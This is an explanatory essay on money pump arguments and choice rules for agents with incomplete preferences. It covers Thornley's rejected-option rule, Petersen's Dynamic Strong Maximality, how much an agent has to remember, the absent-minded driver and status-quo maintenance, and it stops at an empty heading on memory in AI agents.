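Another commenter suggested that the agent first discard the options its preferences exclude, and use the rule only to choose among the rest. This works for the choice between A− and A−−, because discarding A−− leaves only A−. It isn't enough if the agent has given up both A and B and then unexpectedly has to choose between A− and B−, because its preferences exclude neither option and the rule excludes both. The obvious fix is to ignore the rule whenever it would exclude every remaining option.

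Chance events can produce the same deadlock even when the agent knows every offer, as a commenter showed in general terms. Suppose, for example, that an agent turns down a sure $50 for a gamble that pays $100 nine times out of ten and $20 otherwise. It gets $20 and is then offered $49 in exchange. Accepting is plainly sensible, but the rule excludes both taking the $49 and keeping the $20, because each is worse than the $50 the agent rejected. Thornley's proof doesn't cover this tree. Choosing the gamble was reasonable because it was better than $50 at the time, but every option available after the bad luck is worse than $50.

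Thornley accepted the objection and narrowed the rule so that a rejected option counts only if no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned it down. The agent can then take the $49. It ends up with less than it could have had for certain, but Thornley regards this as bad luck and no reason for the agent to revise its preferences.

It's less clear whether the narrower rule covers the agent that expected A+ and found A−−. If the agent had thought several menus were possible, seeing the real one resolved some uncertainty, so the rule no longer applies. If it was certain but wrong, it had no uncertainty to resolve, and the rule, read literally, still excludes both options.

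The trader could also exploit the new condition. In the Single-Souring Money Pump, the trader could toss a coin after the agent gives up the egg and before offering it back for a dollar. The toss has nothing to do with the egg or the album, but it resolves some uncertainty, so the narrower rule no longer excludes A−. Thornley surely doesn't intend this, and he could restrict the condition to uncertainty that affects how good the options are, but the agent would then have to judge which news is relevant. Alternatively, the agent could decide before the toss what to do on each result. Giving up the egg and then buying it back for a dollar whichever way the coin lands is worse than keeping it, and the agent can see that before the toss.

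## Rules that choose among whole plans

The rejected-option rule covers only options the agent has already turned down, so it doesn't stop the agent from paying a dollar at the first node of the Precaution Money Pump. To avoid that, the agent also has to compare what it is about to take with what it could still get. It can do both by comparing whole plans before it makes any choice.

### The Caprice Rule

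Thornley's Caprice Rule uses the model of an agent with gaps as one that is undecided between several rankings, here written as utility functions. The agent does not make a sequence of trades that ends in X if another available sequence ends in some Y such that:

- u(Y) ≥ u(X) on every one of its utility functions, and
- u(Y) > u(X) on at least one of them.

It chooses arbitrarily among the remaining sequences. In this model, preferring Y to X means that both conditions hold.

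Thornley points out that the Caprice Rule implies the rejected-option rule. Suppose the agent turned down Y earlier and could now settle on X, which it likes less. The sequences ending in X and Y were both available at the start, so the Caprice Rule had already ruled out the one ending in X. The Caprice Rule also prevents the agent from settling now for something it likes less than Y if it will be able to settle on Y later.

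Choosing among whole plans avoids the money pump in the single-sweetening case, where the agent can keep the egg (A) or swap it for the album and then choose between B and A+. A+ beats A on every utility function, so the agent rejects the plan of keeping A and ends up with B or A+. The same approach works against the trader who charges a dollar to end the conversation. The agent could hear the offer, refuse it and still have A, so it never chooses to pay the dollar and end up with A−.

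John Wentworth objected that agents rarely know in advance which trades they will be offered, and that small decision trees are a poor model of realistic environments. Thornley replied that an agent can assign probabilities to possible offers. Suppose it thinks that if it swaps A for B, there is a 50% chance that someone will then offer it A+ for B, and it predicts that it would accept with probability p. Swapping is then a lottery that gives A+ with probability 0.5p and B with probability 1 − 0.5p. The agent chooses whichever of A and the lottery it prefers. If it has a gap between them, neither choice is a mistake by its own standards.

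### Suzumura consistency and Strong Maximality

If an agent's preferences come from a set of utility functions in this way, they are always transitive. Petersen's rule starts from a weaker requirement. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, motivates it with a teacher who knows three students' abilities only as ranges of scores:

| Student | Maths | English |
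|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher puts one student above another in a subject only if their ranges don't overlap. Ann beats Bob in maths and their English ranges overlap, so the teacher ranks Ann above Bob. Bob and Carol each beat the other in one subject, so the teacher ranks them equal. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, and the teacher leaves them unranked. In symbols, Ann ≻ Bob ∼ Carol, but Ann ∥ Carol.

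Transitivity would require the teacher to put Ann above Carol, although their scores don't separate them in either subject. Bradley thinks the teacher can reasonably decline to do this. Transitivity would still fail if we swapped the labels, calling students with overlapping scores equal and students with opposite strengths incomparable, which might seem more natural. Carol would then be equal to Ann, and Ann would be above Bob, but Carol and Bob would be unranked.

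The weaker requirement is Suzumura consistency, which the economist Kotaro Suzumura proposed in 1976:

If X₁ ≿ X₂, X₂ ≿ X₃, …, Xₙ₋₁ ≿ Xₙ, then it is not the case that Xₙ ≻ X₁.

The agent may leave the two ends of such a chain unranked, but it may not prefer the last option to the first. The teacher's preferences meet this condition, but the job candidate's cyclic preferences don't. An agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent exactly when it could rank every unranked pair of options, without changing any existing ranking, and end up with complete and transitive preferences.

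Agents with gaps usually choose by Maximality, which permits any option as long as the agent prefers nothing else on the menu to it. If the teacher has one prize to give, Maximality permits giving it to Ann or Carol but not to Bob. Bradley objects that the teacher ranks Bob and Carol equal, so they should be permissible together or not at all. Bradley's alternative, Strong Maximality, works by elimination:

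1. Cross off every option if the agent strictly prefers something else on the menu to it.
2. Cross off every option that the agent ranks equal to one already crossed off.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing more goes.

The teacher crosses off Bob, then Carol, and gives the prize to Ann. If only Ann and Carol are eligible, either may have it.

Bradley proves that, with finitely many options, Strong Maximality always permits at least one option if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent. It permits none of the three posts for the job candidate with cyclic preferences, because for each post there is another that the candidate prefers. When preferences are transitive, Strong Maximality permits the same options as ordinary Maximality, so for the agent with the egg and the album it only rules out options that are worse than something else on the menu.

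### Dynamic Strong Maximality

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* applies Strong Maximality to plans. Let SM(n) be the strongly maximal plans among those the agent can still follow from node n, and let n₀ be the start of the tree. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), a plan p is permissible at n if and only if:

(a) p ∈ SM(n), and

(b) there is no plan q ∈ SM(n) such that q ∈ SM(n₀) and p ∉ SM(n₀).

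Condition (a) means that p is acceptable compared with what is still available. Petersen words (b) as requiring that no other such plan was previously "more choiceworthy" than p. "More choiceworthy" must refer to which plans were acceptable earlier, not which plan the agent prefers. In the Single-Souring Money Pump, the agent at node 2 chooses between B and A−, and it has never preferred B to A−. But at the start it could have kept A, so the plan ending in A− was unacceptable, while the plan ending in B was acceptable. Condition (b) therefore excludes A−.

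Condition (b) removes a plan only when another plan that passes (a) can replace it. So DSM always leaves the agent an option and never makes it choose against a strict preference, even if its preferences are intransitive. The rejected-option rule doesn't guarantee this. Suppose an agent prefers P to Q and Q to R but has a gap between P and R. It can take P, or go on and choose between Q and R. If it goes on, the rejected-option rule excludes Q, because P is better, and the agent has to take R although it prefers Q. A DSM agent would take P at the start, because Q is worse than P and R is worse than Q. If it somehow reached the choice between Q and R, it would take Q.

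DSM also handles the gamble that caused trouble for the rejected-option rule. If the agent cares about expected money, its best plan at the start is to give up the sure $50, gamble, and swap the $20 for $49 if it loses. This plan is worth $94.90 on average. DSM permits the agent to carry it out, so DSM doesn't need Thornley's extra condition about uncertainty.

### The Precaution Money Pump under both rules

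The Caprice Rule needs utility functions, so suppose the agent has two, one favouring the egg and one favouring the album. These numbers reproduce all the preferences and gaps in Gustafsson's pump:

| Plan | Result | Egg function | Album function | Caprice Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $1 at node 1 | A− | 9 | 4 | dropped (A beats it) |
| Pay $2 at node 2 | A−− | 8 | 3 | dropped (A beats it) |
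| Swap at node 3 | B | 5 | 10 | permitted |
| Swap at node 4 | B− | 4 | 9 | dropped (B beats it) |
| Decline everything | A | 10 | 5 | permitted |

The agent never pays, and DSM gives the same result when applied node by node. At node 1, only the plans ending in A and B are strongly maximal, so the agent declines to pay, and it declines again at node 2. At node 3 it can take the album or continue with the plan of declining everything. At node 4 it has a preferential gap between A and B−, so both pass condition (a). Condition (b) then leaves only A, because of the two, only the plan ending in A was acceptable at the start.

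The rules also differ at node 4. The Caprice Rule compares available sequences, and by then the sequence ending in B is no longer available. An agent that applied the rule again at that point, counting only the sequences it could still reach, could take B−. To avoid this, it has to keep to the comparison it made at the start. DSM builds this comparison into condition (b).

Like the rejected-option rule, both rules conflict with Gustafsson's Minimal Unidimensional Precaution.

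### How different kinds of chooser fare

Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if it is immune to every forcing money pump, and *opportunistic* if it is also immune to the non-forcing ones. An opportunistic agent is never permitted to accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, which is a stronger condition than Gustafsson's Principle of Unexploitability.

Decision theorists disagree about how an agent should choose over time, so Petersen treats each approach separately.

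| Chooser | Offers known for certain | Offers involving chance |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic, with Strong Maximality | unexploitable, not opportunistic | no theorem |
| Naive, with DSM | opportunistic | opportunistic if chances don't depend on later plans |
| Sophisticated, with Strong Maximality | not always opportunistic | not always opportunistic |
| Sophisticated, with DSM | opportunistic | opportunistic |
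| Resolute | opportunistic | opportunistic |

A myopic agent looks only at the offer in front of it. Its protection has the simplest proof:

1. Suppose a trader forces the agent through a series of swaps from X₁ to Xₙ, and the agent likes Xₙ less than X₁.
2. At each swap, the agent must have been required to give up what it held. With two options on the menu, Strong Maximality requires this only if the agent strictly prefers the new one.
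3. So Xₙ ≻ Xₙ₋₁, and so on down to X₂ ≻ X₁.
4. By Suzumura consistency, the agent doesn't prefer X₁ to Xₙ. This contradicts step 1.

The myopic agent even avoids the Precaution Money Pump. It sees no reason to pay a dollar for an egg it already has, so it refuses at nodes 1 and 2. But it might turn down the album at node 3 and then accept the album minus a dollar at node 4, so it isn't opportunistic.

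A naive agent considers every plan it could still follow, sets out on one that looks acceptable, and reconsiders at each node. If it uses DSM and knows all the offers, it always ends up following a plan that was strongly maximal at the start. DSM initially permits the plans in SM(n₀), and by Bradley's theorem there is at least one. Suppose the agent sets out on such a plan, p, and reaches node n. Removing options from a menu never makes an acceptable option unacceptable, so p ∈ SM(n). Since p was acceptable at the start and still is, condition (b) now excludes every plan that was unacceptable at the start. The agent can therefore switch only to another plan that was acceptable at the start, and the same is true at every later node.

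When chance determines what happens at some nodes, a plan specifies what to do in each case that might arise. Its value on a utility function u is Σ Pr(i)·u(pᵢ), where pᵢ is what the plan leads to in case i. The agent prefers one plan to another if the first does at least as well on every utility function and better on at least one. Petersen's result for naive agents then also assumes that the agent's preferences between plans stay the same as it moves through the tree, and that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

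The theorem rules out only sure losses, so DSM can still permit a plan that risks a loss. Suppose a trader running the Single-Souring Money Pump tosses a coin before offering the egg back. DSM excludes the plan of buying it back whichever way the coin lands. The agent could instead plan to keep the album on heads and buy back the egg on tails. With the utility functions above, this mixed plan scores 7 on both. Keeping the egg scores 10 and 5, and always taking the album scores 5 and 10, so neither beats the mixed plan on both functions. DSM therefore permits the mixed plan, and on tails the trader collects a dollar. An agent with its own coin could do better by tossing it first, then keeping the egg on tails and taking the album on heads. That plan scores 7.5 on both functions, so DSM would then exclude the plan that uses the trader's coin.

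A sophisticated agent uses backward induction, which is hard to apply when the agent has no single prediction of what it will choose at a later node. Rabinowicz (1995) proposed that the agent solve the tree once for each choice it might make at that node, then pick the best of the solutions. This works for the egg and the album. In the Single-Souring Money Pump, the possible solutions are A and B, but not A−.

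Splitting isn't enough if preferences are merely Suzumura consistent. The earlier agent has P ≻ Q, Q ≻ R and a gap between P and R. Suppose it can take R or go on to choose between P and Q. It predicts that it would choose P over Q, so at the start it compares R with P. It can't rank them, so it may take R, even though it prefers Q to R and could have had Q. This happens because backward induction removes Q before the agent considers R. Petersen states the same kind of failure for ordinary Maximality in the abstract of a 2024 talk, *Dynamic Consistency with Preferential Gaps*, listed on Oxford Talks.

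DSM avoids this because it compares R with everything available at the start, including Q. Petersen proves that sophisticated agents using DSM are opportunistic. Here the result under uncertainty doesn't require probabilities to be independent of later plans, so it covers cases in which a predictor chooses what to offer the agent by forecasting what the agent would do next.

The resolute agent, an idea from the philosopher Edward McClennen, picks a plan and carries it out even if it would later rather do something else. By construction, it never carries out a plan that was worse than another at the start, so Petersen omits the formal derivations for this case. Gustafsson argues that resoluteness has its own problems as a way out of money pumps. But an agent that knows its offers for certain and uses Strong Maximality doesn't need to be resolute, because a plan that was strongly maximal at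 the start never requires the agent to choose against its preferences later, as the argument about naive agents shows.

### Options the agent hadn't thought of

An agent might also meet an option it had never considered, and so had given no probability. Petersen models this as an agent that reaches what it took to be the end of the tree and finds another choice there. Global-DSM extends DSM to such cases. The agent attaches the newly discovered part of the tree to the old tree at the point where it now stands. Let g₀ be the start of this combined tree. A plan p is permissible at the current node n if and only if:

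(i) p ∈ SM(n), and

(ii) there is no plan q ∈ SM(n) such that q ∈ SM(g₀) and p ∉ SM(g₀).

The combined tree leaves out anything the agent might have found on branches it has already passed, because the agent can no longer reach those branches.

This answers the problem of the empty menu, where an agent that expected A+ finds only A− and A−− and the rejected-option rule excludes both. Under Global-DSM, condition (i) removes A−−, and (ii) removes A− only if a better-placed plan is still available. None is, so the agent takes A−. If it has given up both A and B and has to choose between A− and B−, neither was acceptable in the combined tree, so it may take either. (Petersen's model only adds options, but the two conditions work in the same way when an expected option disappears.)

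Surprises can still leave the agent worse off than it could have been. Suppose it keeps the egg because it believes that swapping it leads only to the album, and then learns that it could have gone on to get A+. Petersen attributes this to the agent's ignorance, since an agent that was indifferent between the egg and the album could have made the same choice and regretted it too.

That defence doesn't work for all Suzumura-consistent agents. Suppose the agent with P ≻ Q, Q ≻ R and a gap between P and R first chooses R over P, then finds it can swap R for Q. It ends up with Q, although it prefers P and could have had it. Any consistent completion of its preferences would have ranked P above R, so it would never have taken R. Petersen therefore assumes Transitivity when agents can meet unforeseen options, and Suzumura consistency, the weaker requirement, suffices only when the agent can put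 probabilities on everything it might face. Petersen's later paper *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, which the philosophers' directory PhilPeople lists as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*, also works with incomplete but transitive preferences.

Given Transitivity, a trader gains nothing by surprising the agent with the Single-Souring Money Pump. Suppose the agent swaps the egg for the album, expecting no further trades, and the trader then offers the egg back for a dollar. Keeping the album (B) and buying back the egg (A−) both pass condition (i). In the combined tree, B is strongly maximal and A− isn't, so the agent keeps the album. It does so reliably, despite having a gap between the two, and this kind of choice raises the worry about trammelling.

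## What the agent has to remember

The rejected-option rule makes an agent's choice depend on an option it turned down, and DSM makes it depend on a plan that was acceptable at the start. The option and the plan are no longer available, so the agent needs some information about its past to follow either rule. It doesn't need much, and a log of past trades is only one way to supply it.

### The same offer after different histories

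Suppose two agents have the same preferences over the egg and the album, and a trader offers each a choice between A− and B. One agent started with the egg and just gave it up. The other is a newcomer seeing its first offer. The rejected-option rule excludes A− for the agent that gave up the egg, but the newcomer may take either.

An agent that can't tell whether it has already given up the egg can't follow the rule, because it has to treat the choice the same way in both cases. If it sometimes takes A−, it will sometimes pay a dollar for an egg it could have kept. If it always takes the album (B), it does so even when it never had the egg. On Thornley's behavioural definition, it then prefers B to A−, so it no longer has a preferential gap between them.

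Some arithmetic shows how few ways out there are. Take an agent whose choices depend only on the menu in front of it. Let s be the probability that it picks B from a choice of A or B, p the probability that it picks A− from a choice of A− or B, and q the probability that it picks B− from a choice of A or B−. In the Single-Souring Money Pump, this agent pays the dollar with probability s·p. The trader can also run the pump on an agent that starts with the album, and there the agent pays with probability (1 − s)·q. Both probabilities are zero in only three cases:

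- s = 0 and q = 0, so the agent always takes the egg over the album, with or without a dollar missing from the album.
- s = 1 and p = 0, so it always takes the album over the egg, with or without a dollar missing from the egg.
- p = 0 and q = 0, so it may vary between the egg and the album, but one missing dollar always decides the matter.

An agent with s = 0 or s = 1 has in effect ranked the egg against the album. An agent with p = q = 0 and s in between behaves as if it were indifferent. The agent might still have a gap between a lower pair, such as A− and B, but then the trader can start the same pump there. So an agent whose choices depend only on the current menu can't both keep a preferential gap and be safe from paying.

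### What forgetting costs

A forgetful agent that tosses a fair coin at every preferential gap pays the dollar in a quarter of runs of the Single-Souring Money Pump, so it loses 25 cents a run on average.

The trader can keep going after one run, offering the album whenever the agent holds the egg, and the egg in exchange for the album plus a dollar whenever the agent holds the album. After the first toss, the agent is equally likely to hold either item. From the second offer on, it therefore pays a dollar with probability 1/2 × 1/2, an average of 25 cents per offer. After 101 offers it has paid $25 on average, assuming its gap is wide enough to survive losses of that size. By then it is almost certainly worse off whichever item it holds, since it could have had either for free.

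If the agent forgets its record between the two offers with probability f, it loses 25f cents per run on average. An agent that forgets one time in ten therefore loses an average of 2.5 cents per run.

False memories are less harmful. Suppose the agent wrongly believes that it once turned down X. The rule then makes it avoid every option it likes less than X. If Y is one of these options, anything worse than Y is also worse than X by transitivity, so the agent avoids that too. A false memory can therefore never push the agent from one option on the menu to another that it likes less. At worst, it rules out every option, and the agent has to fall back on ignoring the rule.

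An agent that was unsure of its past could therefore avoid ever paying the trader by assuming that it had turned down every option it might have had. But it would then choose the album over A− even if it had never had A, so its choices would no longer show a preferential gap.

### The shortest record that works

The agent doesn't have to remember everything it has turned down. The best rejected options are enough. Let R be the set of all the options the agent has turned down, and let M be the ones in R to which it prefers nothing else in R. An agent that remembers only M makes the same choices as an agent that remembers all of R:

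1. Suppose the full record R excludes some option Y. Then R contains an X such that X ≻ Y.
2. If X is in M, then M excludes Y as well.
3. If X is not in M, the agent prefers something else in R to X. Since R is finite and strict preferences are transitive, there is some X* in M such that X* ≻ X.
4. Since X* ≻ X and X ≻ Y, transitivity gives X* ≻ Y, so M excludes Y.

M can't exclude anything that R doesn't, because everything in M is also in R.

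At the last node of the Precaution Money Pump, for example, the agent has turned down A−, A−− and B. It can forget A−−, because it prefers A− to A−−. That leaves one version of the egg and one of the album. However many eggs and albums the agent refuses, it has to remember at most one of each. In general, the list is never longer than the largest group of options among which the agent has no strict preferences.

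An agent that doesn't know what offers are coming should keep its whole list of rejected options. If it forgets that it turned down B, it might accept B− when offered it next. An agent that knows the rest of the tree can forget more. At the last node of the Precaution Money Pump, the only options left are A and B−, so the agent only needs to remember that it turned down B. In the Single-Souring Money Pump, it only needs to remember whether it has turned down the egg.

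A log of completed trades and declined offers could leave out an option the agent needs to remember. In the Dual-Souring Money Pump, an agent that goes left has to remember that going right could have led to the egg. The log wouldn't include this, because the agent made no trades and declined no offers on the right-hand branch.

Under Thornley's narrower rule, a rejected option stops counting once some uncertainty resolves, so the agent can keep a shorter record. It can clear its list whenever it learns something relevant, but it has to know whether it learned this before or after each rejection.

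### Position and plan in place of history

An agent that knows the whole decision tree may not need a separate record of the options it rejected. Only one path leads to each node, so if the agent knows which node it is at, it can work out what it did to get there and what it gave up.

Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) formalizes how an agent's position relates to its history. The paper groups nodes that the agent can't tell apart into an *information set*. The agent's *experience* at a node is the sequence of information sets it has passed through and the actions it took there. A decision problem has *perfect recall* if any two nodes in the same information set have the same experience. If the agent can tell every node apart, the problem automatically has perfect recall.

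But the agent still has to work out where it is, and it may not be able to tell from the options on offer. The newcomer and the agent that gave up the egg face the same choice between A− and B. The agent is already holding the album at the second node of the Single-Souring Money Pump. That is some evidence of where it is, but the newcomer might have arrived with an album too.

The agent could also store a plan. Before the first offer, it tosses a coin once to choose between the egg and the album. It then only has to remember the result and keep taking the branch that leads there, even if it no longer knows that it ever had an egg. If the result is the album, the agent accepts the first swap and refuses the second.

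The forgetful agent loses money because it tosses a coin afresh at each choice. If it tossed only once, before the first move, it would end up with the egg half of the time, the album half of the time, and never with A−. Piccione and Rubinstein call randomising at each choice a *behavioural strategy* and randomising once at the start a *mixed strategy*.

A stored plan has weaknesses that a record of rejected options doesn't. When chance affects the later offers, the agent has to store an instruction for each possible result instead of a single target outcome. The plan also covers only what the agent foresaw. Suppose the agent gives up the egg, intending to take the album, but the album turns out to be damaged beyond repair. The trader then offers a choice between A− and a signed first edition, which the agent can't rank against either version of the egg. An agent that remembers turning down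 the egg will take the first edition, but one that remembers only its plan to take the album might take A−.

To follow DSM, the rule from *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, an agent needs to know which plans were acceptable at the start. It can keep a list of those plans, or work them out again at each node if it still knows the decision tree and where it is in it.

### An agent that knows it will forget

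An agent without a reliable memory might at least know that about itself, and plan for it. The best-known example is the absent-minded driver of Piccione and Rubinstein. The driver is sitting in a bar late at night, planning the trip home along a highway with two exits:

- The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0).
- The second exit leads home (payoff 4).
- Driving past both exits leads to a motel (payoff 1).

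The two intersections look the same, and at each of them the driver won't remember whether there has already been one.

A driver with a working memory would take the second exit and get 4. The absent-minded driver can't carry out that plan, because it calls for different actions in situations that look identical. Always exiting gives 0 and never exiting gives 1. Tossing a coin at each intersection is better than either. If the driver continues with probability p, the expected payoff is

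(1 − p)·0 + p(1 − p)·4 + p²·1 = 4p − 3p².

A forgetful driver who decides by flipping a fair coin gets 1.25 on average. The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which gives an average of 4/3, a third of what a driver with a memory would get.

Piccione and Rubinstein consider the example a paradox because merely reaching an intersection seems to give the driver a reason to abandon the plan. Suppose the plan is never to exit, which is worth 1. At an intersection, the driver thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting seems to be worth 2. The problem remains if the driver can toss coins. Under the best random plan, the driver at an intersection gives a probability of 0.6 to its being the first, and on that belief would rather continue with probability 1/3 than with the planned 2/3. Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations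 when planning and when at an intersection are different but not inconsistent.

The driver's case is extreme because the same situation comes up twice on a single trip. Agents who deal with the trader have forgotten an earlier move, a milder problem that Piccione and Rubinstein also count as imperfect recall. A small example shows what planning can do about this. Suppose a coin toss determines how the trader begins. On heads, the trader offers to swap the album for the agent's egg, and then offers the choice between A− and B. On tails, the agent has no egg and the trader goes straight to that choice. The agent knows all this, but when it faces the choice between A− and B, it won't know how the coin landed.

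If the agent gives up the egg half of the time, and takes A− half of the time whenever it meets the choice, its results are:

| Plan | A | A− | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up the egg half the time, take A− half the time | 2/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Never give up the egg, take A− a quarter of the time | 4/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 |

The second plan gives the agent the album just as often, and in a quarter of all runs it gives the agent A instead of A−. Every plan that sometimes gives up the egg and sometimes takes A− can be improved in a similar way. So a forgetful agent with foresight can avoid the loss, but it has to decide in advance never to give up the egg or never to take A−.

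An agent that never gives up the egg can also rely on knowledge of its own policy instead of memory. Whenever it faces a choice between A− and B, it can infer that the coin landed tails and that it has turned down nothing, so it can take either. Similar reasoning doesn't settle what the driver should do. A driver who expects to exit at any intersection must be at the first one, and should therefore continue. But a driver who expects to continue can't tell which intersection this is, and has a reason to exit.

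Piccione and Rubinstein assume that the driver can't use notes or other external devices, which sets aside the question of how much memory is worth paying for. In the Single-Souring Money Pump, remembering one bit is worth 25 cents a run to a coin-tossing agent.

### Holding on to what it has

An agent can also avoid the loss by looking only at what it currently holds. Under status-quo maintenance, it swaps that holding only for something it strictly prefers. This is Wentworth's old suggestion, and the economist Michael Mandler has defended it at length. In *Economics without Preferences*, Mandler writes that people who lack a preference can't choose arbitrarily without endangering goals they do have, such as being wealthier, and that sticking to the status quo is the most obvious way to remove the danger.

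An agent that only trades up and can always keep what it holds never accepts anything worse than an offer it has refused, so it needs no record of those offers beyond its current holding. Suppose it trades H for Y, so Y ≻ H, but it earlier refused some X ≻ Y while holding H′. Because the agent only trades up, H′ is either H itself or something it likes less than H. So X ≻ Y ≻ H, and H is at least as good as H′, which gives X ≻ H′. The agent would then have accepted X, which contradicts the refusal.

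Its choices may look odd to an observer, though. If the agent holds the album, it won't swap it for A+. If it holds A, it won't swap it for the album, but it will swap it for A+. An observer who treated each choice as a preference would conclude that the agent prefers the album to A+, A+ to A, and A to the album, which is a cycle. But the agent never trades its way around this cycle, because once it has the album, it won't trade it for any of these versions of the egg.

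Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, linked incomplete preferences to rational choices that are not transitive. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, argues that an agent can always violate Completeness or Transitivity without making decisions that leave it worse off. Which of the two it can violate depends on what "preference" means. If preferences are the agent's judgements about its own welfare, they can be incomplete. If they are its choices, sequences of those choices can be intransitive. In both cases, the agent protects itself by keeping the status quo unless something clearly better comes along.

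The policy also explains some behaviour that economists usually treat as irrational. Suppose someone can't rank the wedding album against any sum between $50 and $200. They won't sell the album for less than $200 if they own it, or pay more than $50 for it if they don't. Owning the album seems to make it four times as valuable, which looks like the endowment effect. Status-quo maintenance explains these prices with one unchanging, incomplete set of preferences. Another explanation is that people's preferences change with what they own, but Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this turns one person into a set of distinct agents, so nobody can judge whether a decision left that person better or worse off.

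*Choices without preferences* (2025), published in *Psychological Review*, defends a similar view. It divides a decision into an evaluation phase and an implementation phase, in which a person acts on preferences that may be incomplete. It attributes the endowment effect to conservatism in implementation rather than to loss aversion. Toby Handfield uses the same policy for a different purpose in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* (2013). Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have argued that "better than" is not transitive. Handfield suggests that agents may instead regard some options as incommensurate, and reasonably stay with the status quo to avoid bad sequences of choices among them.

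Status-quo maintenance has two drawbacks. First, the agent can miss gains, as in the single-sweetening case, where it never gets A+. If a generous trader kept repeating the two offers in that case, a forgetful coin-tosser would gain 25 cents per offer from the second offer on, the same amount it loses per offer to the ordinary trader, while the conservative agent would gain nothing. Second, the policy gives no guidance when the agent can't keep what it has. In the Dual-Souring Money Pump, an agent that has gone left must choose between A− and B, neither of which is the egg it started with.

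Wentworth and Lorell describe a conservative agent that keeps anchovy pizza when it has anchovy and mushroom pizza when it has mushroom, and refuses to swap either for the other. The agent is path-dependent, since what it ends up with depends on where it began, but it only needs to know its current pizza to make each choice. Wentworth once thought there was nothing wrong with this. He changed his mind in *Why Not Subagents?*, written with Lorell, because the agent could do better by its own standards if it committed in advance to certain trades it would otherwise refuse.

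### Caution and fixed tie-breaks

An agent that takes precautions needs no memory, because it only looks ahead. But Gustafsson designed the Precaution Money Pump for such an agent, and the agent loses a dollar in it every time.

The forgetful coin-tosser does better in that pump if it doesn't look ahead. Like any myopic agent, it never pays at the first two nodes. It tosses a coin at each of the other two and ends up with the album half of the time, the egg a quarter of the time, and the album minus a dollar a quarter of the time. Its average loss is 25 cents, compared with a dollar for the agent that looks ahead but ignores its past.

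A fixed tie-break also needs no memory. The agent resolves its gaps the same way every time, for example by always taking the album. *Choices without preferences* calls such policies "coherently arbitrary", and the coherence is essential. An agent that always takes the new option when in doubt also follows a fixed policy, but in the Single-Souring Money Pump it swaps the egg for the album and the album for A−, and pays a dollar on every run. A tie-break is safe if it follows a single ranking that agrees with every strict preference the agent already has. An agent with such a tie-break reliably chooses the album over the egg, so on the behavioural definition it no longer has a gap between them.

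The table shows where each way of choosing can lead. The coin-tosser in the first row considers one offer at a time.

| Way of choosing | What it needs from the past | Single-Souring Money Pump | Single-sweetening case | Precaution Money Pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | nothing | A, B or A− | A, B or A+ | A, B or B− |
| Precautionary backward induction | nothing | A | B or A+ | A− |
| Status-quo maintenance | current holding | A | A | A |
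| Fixed tie-break for the album | nothing | B | B | B |
| Rejected-option rule | best rejected options | A or B | A, B or A+ | A, B or A− |
| DSM | plans acceptable at the start | A or B | B or A+ | A or B |

The rejected-option rule can still lead to A− in the Precaution Money Pump because the agent has turned nothing down at the first node. Only the fixed tie-break and DSM avoid every outcome that is worse than another the agent could have had. Unlike the tie-break agent, the DSM agent will sometimes choose the egg and sometimes the album, but it has to know something about its past.

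### Do money pumps assume forgetful agents?

The LessWrong post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, which is about cyclic preferences, objects that Gustafsson's arguments only work on agents that can't remember. It points out that an agent could look at the whole tree, pick an outcome in which it hasn't been pumped, and stick to the plan of reaching it. Someone who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions could then refuse the trade that completes the pump. Decision-Tree Separability rules out this strategy, which the post takes to mean that "agents have no memory".

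Decision-Tree Separability limits which facts bear on whether a choice is rational, but it doesn't limit what the agent can know. The agent might remember giving up the egg in every detail and, according to the principle, still be free to take A−. Gustafsson explained in a forum reply to Thornley that he objects because the agent has no reason to rule out A− at node 2, whatever it remembers. A better memory won't settle whether the past can provide such a reason, because that is a question about rationality.

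The post has a point about behaviour, however. An agent that remembers everything but never uses its memory to make choices acts like an agent that remembers nothing. If both toss coins at their gaps, both lose 25 cents a run. So anyone who uses money pumps to predict what capable agents will be like has to assume either that the agents can't tell their histories apart or that they won't use that information. Neither assumption is obviously true.

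One forum answer accepts that the assumption is unrealistic and attributes this to the underlying theory. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern single choices between lotteries, without a past or future. To apply them to a lifetime of decisions, we would have to rank every possible course of the whole future as a single outcome, which no agent could do. Another answer argues that introducing memory is fighting the hypothetical. On this view, the memoryless agent is a toy model, and the real question is whether a preference ordering is the right way to describe systems that try to achieve things in the world.

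A commenter replied that "trying to achieve things in the world" is too loose, because it also describes an agent that cares about the course of events and not just the final state. This suggests another way to defend the agent with the egg and the album. We could count "A− after giving up A" and "A− as a first offer" as different outcomes, and say that the agent prefers the album to the first but not to the second. Its choice at node 2 would then follow from its preferences, without a special rule about the past.

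Under this redescription, money pumps would no longer rule out any behaviour, even cyclic choices. As another commenter noted, citing the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, if an agent's utility function can range over entire histories of the universe, then any behaviour maximises some utility function. The redescription also doesn't save any memory. To prefer the album to "A− after giving up A", but not to "A− as a first offer", the agent has to know which of them it is about to get.

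### Memory in present AI agents

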